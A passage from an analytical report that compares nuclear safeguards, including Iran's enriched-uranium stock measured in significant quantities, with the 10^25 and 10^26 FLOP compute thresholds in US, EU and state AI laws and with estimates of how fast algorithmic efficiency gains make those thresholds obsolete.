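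Kemp qualifies his own argument in an interview, MIT News' *3 Questions*. He accepts that a state must still know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not. Technical barriers make such weaknesses worse, so he allows that controls can still matter for a small group of states. That group includes some of the governments that other countries least want to see armed.

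The best-known cases also suggest that outside help made a difference. Iraq's programme made little progress until disaffected German engineers brought it a modified Urenco design. Iran received blueprints and components in 1987 but did not test its first complete set of connected centrifuges until April 2006. These cases don't refute Kemp, because a state may buy a design that it could have developed, and Iran suspended its programme for part of that time. But they make it plausible that export controls delay a state by years. Kemp's strongest evidence concerns demand, and comes from countries that could have built weapons but chose not to. Italy and Sweden, for example, both developed centrifuges and went no further. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that American experts have argued over supply and demand since 1945 and doubts that one article will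 settle the debate.

Controls on uranium can partly make up for weaker controls on centrifuges. Kemp and his co-authors proposed in 2008 that inspectors track natural uranium from the point where a factory turns it into gas, and that states store enriched uranium away from the centrifuges, in a form that a plant can't readily enrich further. They did not expect this to be a complete solution, since a state might also produce the gas in secret. A known quantity remains useful even after centrifuges have spread, because even a small plant needs tonnes of uranium to make one SQ.

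### Laser enrichment

On 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed what could become the first commercial plant to enrich uranium with lasers. The lasers are tuned to give energy mostly to atoms or molecules containing one isotope, so that the plant can separate them from those containing the other. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026), the developer, Global Laser Enrichment, may install capacity of up to 6 million SWU a year at Paducah. It intends to rework the depleted uranium that older plants left there, and may also produce reactor fuel enriched to up to 8%.

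The company has not yet made its final investment decision. *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026) gives 2030 as the target for commercial production. Some caution about that date is reasonable, because the United States spent about $2 billion on an earlier laser process before abandoning it, and a laser plant of the same capacity that the NRC licensed in North Carolina in 2012 has not been built.

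Developers expect laser enrichment to use less energy and capital than centrifuges, but no commercial plant exists to test this. If they are right, the cost of an SQ will fall again. The effect on proliferation may be modest, because most states can already afford the old centrifuge that Kemp describes, and it is much better understood than lasers.

### Iran's uranium, measured in SQs

The IAEA's latest estimate is that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% in June 2025. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 SQs. News reports that mention "10 nuclear weapons", such as one that ThePrint carried in February 2026, use this calculation. Friess and colleagues list earlier estimates of 123.5 kg in February 2024 and 274.8 kg a year later, which come to about 3 and 6.6 SQs if all of that uranium was at 60%. The count also depends on the IAEA's convention for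 the size of an SQ. With the 3 kg value that Cochran and Paine proposed, the June 2025 stock would amount to 88 SQs.

Weapons designers prefer uranium enriched above 90%. Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes nearly all the separative work needed to reach 90%, even though 60 is only two-thirds of 90. The table starts with one tonne of natural uranium and uses the formula above, with tails of 0.3% at each level.

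| Enrichment | Uranium remaining | Separative work so far | Share of the work to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (power reactor fuel) | 87 kg | 630 SWU | 71% |
| 20% (where HEU begins) | 21 kg | 800 SWU | 90% |
| 60% (Iran's stock) | 6.9 kg | 860 SWU | 98% |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 4.6 kg | 880 SWU | 100% |

Most of the effort goes into removing the bulk of the uranium-238 at the start, when the plant has to process the full tonne. By the time the uranium is enriched to 60%, less than 7 kg is left to process. Israeli and American bombing in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but it did not reverse the enrichment already done. The IAEA and Western governments believe most of the enriched stock is intact.

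Because a significant quantity (SQ) is a fixed amount of material, governments can compare Iran's SQ counts for 2024 and 2025 without knowing which centrifuges it used or how much electricity they consumed. If the IAEA had measured the danger by the cost of producing the material, it would have had to revise its measure whenever centrifuges improved, and figures for different years would not be comparable. The advantage of a fixed quantity is limited, however, because the count is only as reliable as the last inspection.

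The 440.9 kg figure for Iran's stock is an estimate for 13 June 2025. The IAEA reported on 1 September 2026 that it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). Nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further strikes. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026, but Iran has not let them return to the sites bombed in June 2025 (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

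Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began on the day IAEA inspectors were due to see it. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The 60% uranium needs so little further enrichment that even a small plant would matter. The IAEA's default goal for unirradiated HEU is to detect the loss of one SQ within a month, but by the date of that report it had been unable to check a stock of more than ten SQs for seventeen months.

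## How the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP lines were set and what they count

Legislators had no physical minimum on which to base a threshold for AI, unlike the IAEA with plutonium, so they chose round numbers near the amount of compute used to train the largest models of the time. The White House introduced 10^26 FLOP as a stopgap in 2023, and three US states have since written it into law.

### From a stopgap to state law

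President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) calls it the first "living example" of a compute threshold. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and to update the definition regularly. Until the secretary did so, the reporting duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

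The order also set a much lower interim threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It did not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that a specialised model might help someone design a pathogen after far less training than a general chatbot needs. The state laws have no biological threshold. California's law covers only models trained on a broad data set, so it probably wouldn't cover a model trained almost entirely on DNA, whatever its size.

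Under a third interim figure, for hardware, companies had to report any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the figures for models and clusters are reasonably consistent.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, came out the following month. By that estimate, no model above the threshold was publicly released while the order was in force, although companies also had to report planned training.

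By then 10^26 had already appeared in a California bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Before passing it, the legislature added a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), dropped the cost condition but kept 10^26, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

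New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Legislators then rewrote it to bring it in line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois enacted its own law on 6 July 2026. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold matches the one in the executive order.

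Copying the number benefits developers, who face the same threshold in all three states. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the result as "essentially a national framework", created without federal action. But the White House had intended the number to last only until the Commerce Department defined a better one. The IAEA's values were also provisional at first, but a kilogram of plutonium did not become more dangerous while they stayed in place.

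### Why powers of ten

The European threshold dates from the same year as the American one. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act "initially" sets 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models. Epoch AI's count of models at or above that level starts with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In that year, only the most advanced models reached 10^25 FLOP, and none reached 10^26. Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026) reports that the count had risen to 33 models from 12 developers by June 2025.

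No experiment had shown that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the risk from models at any given level of compute is highly uncertain. A threshold may be low enough to catch many harmless models or high enough to miss dangerous ones. A figure such as 3.7 × 10^25 would have implied more precision than the evidence supported.

A more exact figure would also have made little practical difference. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. By choosing 10^26 rather than the EU's 10^25, the American government in effect delayed coverage of the largest models by about that long. The actual gap between GPT-4 and Grok-3 was 23 months.

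The Commission explained more fully how it chose a different threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which it uses to judge whether a model is "general-purpose" at all. Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. The Commission's working paper of early 2025 had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) raised this tenfold in July and explained why in a footnote. Several example models in the draft fell below 10^23, but universities and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, so the Commission decided they were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

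The Commission thus changed the threshold by a factor of ten because it had changed its mind about whom to regulate, without any new evidence about what the models could do. It associates 10^23 FLOP with a model of about one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. Such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

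The Commission also treats 10^23 FLOP as only a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, and neither is one that only plays chess. A versatile model below 10^23 can still qualify. The guidelines describe compute as an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but as the best basis for a criterion at present.

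### What crossing a line does

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological data) | Developer reports plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
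| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Model is a "frontier model"; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | As in California, plus a disclosure filing | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | As in California, plus yearly outside audits | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 |

The dates for New York come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and those for Illinois come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the act.

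The EU threshold is still the original 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the version of the law in force since July 2026. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore classifies it as having "systemic risk". The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, under the Act's recitals, developers are expected to know in advance, because training on this scale takes considerable planning.

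A developer can use the notification to argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, even while the developer contests the classification. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the developer.

The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the same class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must weigh the criteria in an annex to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute. This power matters a good deal if capable models come to need less training compute, because the EU can add them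 to the class without changing the threshold, provided somebody notices them first.

Developers of models in this class must carry out the evaluations, risk assessments, incident reporting and security measures described earlier. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

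California defines any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model. The state uses no presumption or designation, and a developer has no procedure for showing that its model is harmless. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state encourages reports of incidents involving models below 10^26 but does not require them.

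Heavier duties begin when the developer and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The developer must then publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

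The civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these large companies. A well-funded start-up with few sales could train a model well above 10^26 FLOP and face only the lighter duties, with no fine under that clause for ignoring them. The legislature seems to have accepted this knowingly, since it warned in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still lists which companies to cover among the design questions facing California.

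The other two states added a few provisions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises penalties to $3 million for repeat violations. It also bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is closer to a licence than anything in California, although the statement mostly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

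All three laws mainly require disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good argument for flexible duties, but it applies equally to the compute threshold, a prescriptive rule that determines who owes those duties.

### What goes into the count

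In all three states, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more selective set of data. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model because the total, 1.1 × 10^26, exceeds 10^26, even though neither stage does so alone.

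In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued against adding fine-tuning compute to the total. They pointed out that the research linking compute to performance measured only pretraining. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in any large model they knew of, so including it would seldom change whether a model crossed the threshold. They also argued that repeatedly recalculating the total would be impractical, because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

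They also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. That gives legislators a reason to care about these later stages, but counting operations captures very little of the gain. If a step uses 1% of the compute and improves the model as much as a fivefold increase would, the official total rises by only 1%. The states' rule is more useful as a precaution, because a threshold that counted only pretraining would miss a large part of training if developers moved it into reinforcement learning.

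The European count is broader still because it includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 5 × 10^25 to generate the training data with an older model. The European total is 1.1 × 10^26. California's text doesn't mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its total there is 6 × 10^25 and that the law doesn't apply.

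Developers also can't avoid the Commission's test by producing a compact version of a large model, for instance by distillation, which means training a small model on the large one's outputs. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), such variants still count as general-purpose models if the larger model met the test.

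Companies that modify someone else's model are treated more leniently. In the Commission's view, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that is more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and very few companies would use that much to adapt a model. Even then, a company modifying an ordinary general-purpose model need only document its own changes and new data. California's SB 1047 similarly had a separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, set at 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 has no fine-tuning threshold, but its definition of a frontier developer appears to require that the company itself used more than 10^26 operations, which would exclude most firms that adapt an existing model.

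The units also differ slightly. The American laws count both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU counts only floating-point operations. Nearly all training uses floating-point arithmetic today, but Heim and Koessler note that this could change. If it did, a developer might argue that much of its training compute no longer counted toward the EU threshold.

### The case for a first filter

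Although there was little evidence for any particular number, Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter, as do Pistillo and colleagues, including Heim, in an article for the Institute for Law & AI. Their main reason is that a developer can easily calculate it before training begins. Other indicators come too late for that purpose. The number of users, for example, is unknown until release.

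Outsiders can also check it to some extent. Most developers rent or buy so much computing that it is hard to conceal from their supplier, and a cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Biden's order would have relied on this. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models that could be useful in cyberattacks. The interim threshold there was also 10^26 operations. The check is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because no independent supplier keeps the records.

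A compute threshold also spares small developers, because compute tracks cost. At the rental price used earlier, even 10^25 FLOP costs about $12 million, more than nearly all universities and most start-ups can afford. That protection weakens as chips become cheaper, but California's revenue test gives small developers further protection. Some of the companies that would have to comply supported the idea. Pistillo and colleagues cite a May 2023 proposal from OpenAI for a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and a Microsoft paper from the same month suggesting that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today".

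Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, consider compute a poor final test of risk. Heim and Koessler would let a regulator require some precautions based on compute alone, but only if the developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. They also think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Pistillo and colleagues want any threshold to come with a way to update it, which the EU and the states have provided for in different ways. However, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to changing the EU's threshold.

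The AI researcher Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that compute is a weak proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she overlooked the limited role they intended for thresholds. Their reply is persuasive on the first objection, because a filter can be crude if better tests follow. It is much less persuasive on obsolescence, because a filter is useful only while the models that need testing are trained with enough compute to trigger it.

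## How algorithmic progress lowers the compute a capability needs

The faster training methods improve, the sooner a fixed compute threshold becomes obsolete. Most published estimates of the efficiency gain are between 1.5-fold and threefold a year, while rumours from inside AI companies put it at tenfold. Some of this disagreement is factual, but much of it arises because researchers use the same name for different measurements.

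### Effective compute

Training compute counts operations, however well or badly a developer uses them. To allow for better methods, researchers multiply the count by an efficiency factor:

effective compute = C × A(t)

Effective compute is C × A(t), where C is the training compute in FLOP and A(t) is the gain in efficiency since a reference year, in which A equals 1. If methods have become four times as efficient since 2023, a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, so it should produce a model about as good as one that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023. The AI laws set their thresholds on C alone.

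Nobody can observe A directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually infer it the way economists infer productivity growth. They take the total improvement in capability, work out how much of it the extra compute accounts for, and credit the rest to algorithms. If they underestimate the compute behind a model, they will overestimate A for that model.

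For language models, the starting point is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. To estimate A, researchers add the date:

loss = floor + a / (g × N)^α + b / (h × D)^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The floor is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit the constants a, b, α and β to data from real models. The factors g and h depend on the date. Both equal 1 in the reference year and then grow at a steady rate. If g has reached 1.4, each parameter counts as 1.4 parameters in the reference year.

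Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer who only wants to match the old loss can divide N by g and D by h, and needs g × h times less compute. A is this product, so it is 2.8 when g is 1.4 and h is 2.

### The estimates of 2020 and 2024

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made the best-known early measurement in 2020. They took the accuracy that AlexNet, an image-recognition model, had reached in 2012 and found the least compute a later model had needed to match it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this requirement had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, which means it halved about every 15 months. The method needs no formula and is hard to dispute, but it covers one task, at a level of accuracy that soon became unremarkable.

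In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the scaling-law method to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Their interval runs from about 2 to 22 months, or from a 64-fold to a 1.5-fold gain each year, so the study is much better evidence that algorithms improved than of how fast they did. They acknowledge that the benchmark data were noisy.

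Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold over the eleven years. That is 2.5-fold a year, slightly slower than halving the compute needed every eight months. More compute still improved performance more than better algorithms did. Over roughly the same period, training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude, while efficiency grew by a little over four.

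Large models and good methods tend to arrive together, so a statistical fit can misattribute the effect of one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could cut the estimated total gain about tenfold. Spread over eleven years, that would lower the yearly gain only from 2.5-fold to about twofold.

### Architecture, data and training recipe

A developer can get more capability from each operation by changing the model's architecture, training it on better data or improving the training recipe. The recipe includes the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting parameters after each error, and the schedule that sets how large those adjustments are.

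The largest architectural change was the transformer, introduced in 2017, which processes all the tokens of a passage in parallel and underlies nearly all current language models. It replaced the LSTM, a network that reads tokens one at a time. Gundlach and colleagues tested this change and several smaller ones by ablation. They replaced one component of a small modern transformer at a time with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

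Most components gave a gain of less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but when the researchers made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9 because the improvements partly overlap. They then multiplied this by estimates from other studies for changes they had not tested: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model on each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. The result was 76, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

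They ran no experiments on data. Such experiments are hard to do with loss as the measure, because a model's loss depends on how closely the test text resembles its training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided this problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They collected a representative public recipe and a representative public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

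The 2019 data set contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. By 2025, public data sets drew on the whole web, and their makers had trained classifiers to select the text that most improves a model.

Gundlach and colleagues found that architecture mattered most, while Patel and Han found that data did. The two results are more compatible than they seem, because Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and so leaves out the biggest architectural change. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on models since then. Much of it kept very large runs from breaking down, which let developers use more compute but did little for the efficiency of small runs. Some engineering advances also shorten training or save energy without changing the number of operations. These advances lower the cost of 10^26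 FLOP but don't change A.

### Why larger runs gain more

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the gap between 76 and 22,000 comes from scale. Their ablations used tiny models, and some improvements help more in larger runs. To check, they trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

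The reason is that the loss of the two designs falls at different rates as compute grows. Write the part of the loss above the floor as a × C^(−α) for the old method and b × C^(−β) for the new one, with β larger than α. Setting the two losses equal gives the factor f by which the new method cuts the compute that the old one would need:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C cancels out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is a quarter larger than α, C has an exponent of 0.2, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.6. The gain would then grow a hundredfold between 10^16 and 10^26 FLOP without any improvement to the method.

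A correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data had a similar effect. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and his colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed in the Chinchilla paper that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes little compute in a small run but much more in a large one.

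Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute budgets of 2023. At that scale, moving from the LSTM to an early transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. Together, these changes reduce it by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 a year. The first two changes, whose effects depend on scale, account for 88% of the total reduction on a logarithmic scale.

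The result extrapolates a long way from very small models, and a slight error in the LSTM's exponent would change it considerably. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments don't cover reinforcement learning or anything after 2023. They are still the most direct test so far of where the gains came from, and they make it hard to defend a single rate of algorithmic progress for training runs of all sizes.

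| Estimate | Period | Scale | Total gain | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (images) | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 44× | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Models of many sizes | 22,000× | 2.8× (interval 1.5× to 64×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | 2012–2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,360× | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 2012–2023 | About 10^15 FLOP | 76× | 1.5× |
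| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 10^19 FLOP | 44× | 1.9× |

### What a developer with a small budget gains

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that companies with large budgets have gained far more from new algorithms than small developers have. They write that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might be worth only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give for hardware. But the factor of 20 excludes improvements in data and tokens. With those included, their total is 76, more than double the hardware gain.

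Careful data selection may even favour small developers. Patel and Han suspect that it helps small models most, because they have no capacity to spare for poor text, while a very large model has room for almost anything. Their 44-fold gain is for 10^19 FLOP, which costs about $12 at the rental price used earlier.

At the same rate, the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would cost about $16,000, and $1 million would buy 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A start-up or a modest government programme can therefore afford runs large enough to get the full benefit of the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Scale dependence mainly holds back hobbyists and many university groups, unless newer methods help only in still larger runs.

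*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another reading of the evidence, in which the slow progress in small runs partly reflects where researchers put their effort. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale and neglected the rest. If so, a developer who could not get more chips might find improvements that the large companies never looked for.

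Secrecy could hold small developers back more than their smaller scale does. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how systems trained with less compute catch up with the frontier, and assumes for simplicity that every developer benefits from the same efficiency gains. In practice, a leading company can keep its data and methods secret, which would slow the catching up. In the model, smaller developers still catch up eventually as long as the field shares some progress.

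### Davidson's reply

Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts models without improving the method. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers whether AI systems that improve algorithms could set off runaway progress without any more chips. He accepts that if past gains depended on growing compute, they are a poor guide to what would happen when compute stands still. But he thinks this matters little for the figures that AI companies use internally, because he guesses that they compare each new model with their own methods of a few months or a year earlier, and compute has not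 grown much in that time.

He illustrates the point with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model with 2025 methods, so it reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3. Some of that gain is due to the larger training run. To exclude that part, the company could train a model with 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

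On these numbers the correction is modest, whereas a comparison with the LSTM includes a decade of growth in compute. Davidson guesses that the rumoured tenfold yearly gains come from year-on-year calculations of this kind, and he asks companies to publish the data that would settle the matter. Until they do, his reply rests on that guess. It also applies only to leading companies. In another of his invented examples, mixture-of-experts designs give a 4-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP but only a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20. A developer working at 10^20 gets the smaller gain however often anyone measures progress.

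### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, data that companies rarely share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes pretraining loss as a basis for comparing developers and for common safety standards. He writes that the urgency of shared standards outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where the company stands.

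The published quantity is log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values correspond to typical probabilities for the correct token of 37%, 40% and 47%.

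In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record of pretraining losses. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had held out of training. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A year at the new rate would equal nearly twice the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

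Steady growth in compute would not produce such a bend. With an exponent of about 0.1, close to the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining loss above the floor. Each increase therefore removes less loss than the one before, and the curve should flatten. OpenAI must have increased its compute much faster than before, improved its methods, or both.

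We can't tell from the record how much C and A each contributed, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. By a rough calculation with the same exponent, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 6 times the effective compute if the floor is zero, and about 95 times if the floor is 0.5. Either multiple could come mostly from C or mostly from A.

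*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from public information that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research in a model code-named Spud around March 2026, and followed with a series of larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition. On this account, algorithms and larger runs both contributed to the sevenfold acceleration, which was partly due to applying accumulated research all at once. This is the most plausible explanation so far, though gw does not claim to be certain of it. If it is right, nobody should project the 2026 rate far into the future.

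Some of the bend may come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to fit more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. Without a correction, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was, and the acceleration would look greater. The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artifact, but Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is concerned that it might be.

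Critics also point out that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code. Ivanov found some evidence against this worry in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. In the 19 models he studied, loss on code and loss on web text were strongly correlated, and his results barely changed depending on which he used. OpenAI's models may behave differently.

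Anthropic followed on 4 December, when Kaplan published its own loss curve, which also falls over time. Loss levels are not comparable across companies because the tokenizers and test texts differ. McCandlish's disclosure the same day about models below 10^26 FLOP is better evidence for the role of algorithms than either curve, because it suggests that larger runs do not account for all of the year's progress. But Anthropic gave no figure for A, and a developer's claims about its own methods are hard to check.

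### Gains that loss leaves out

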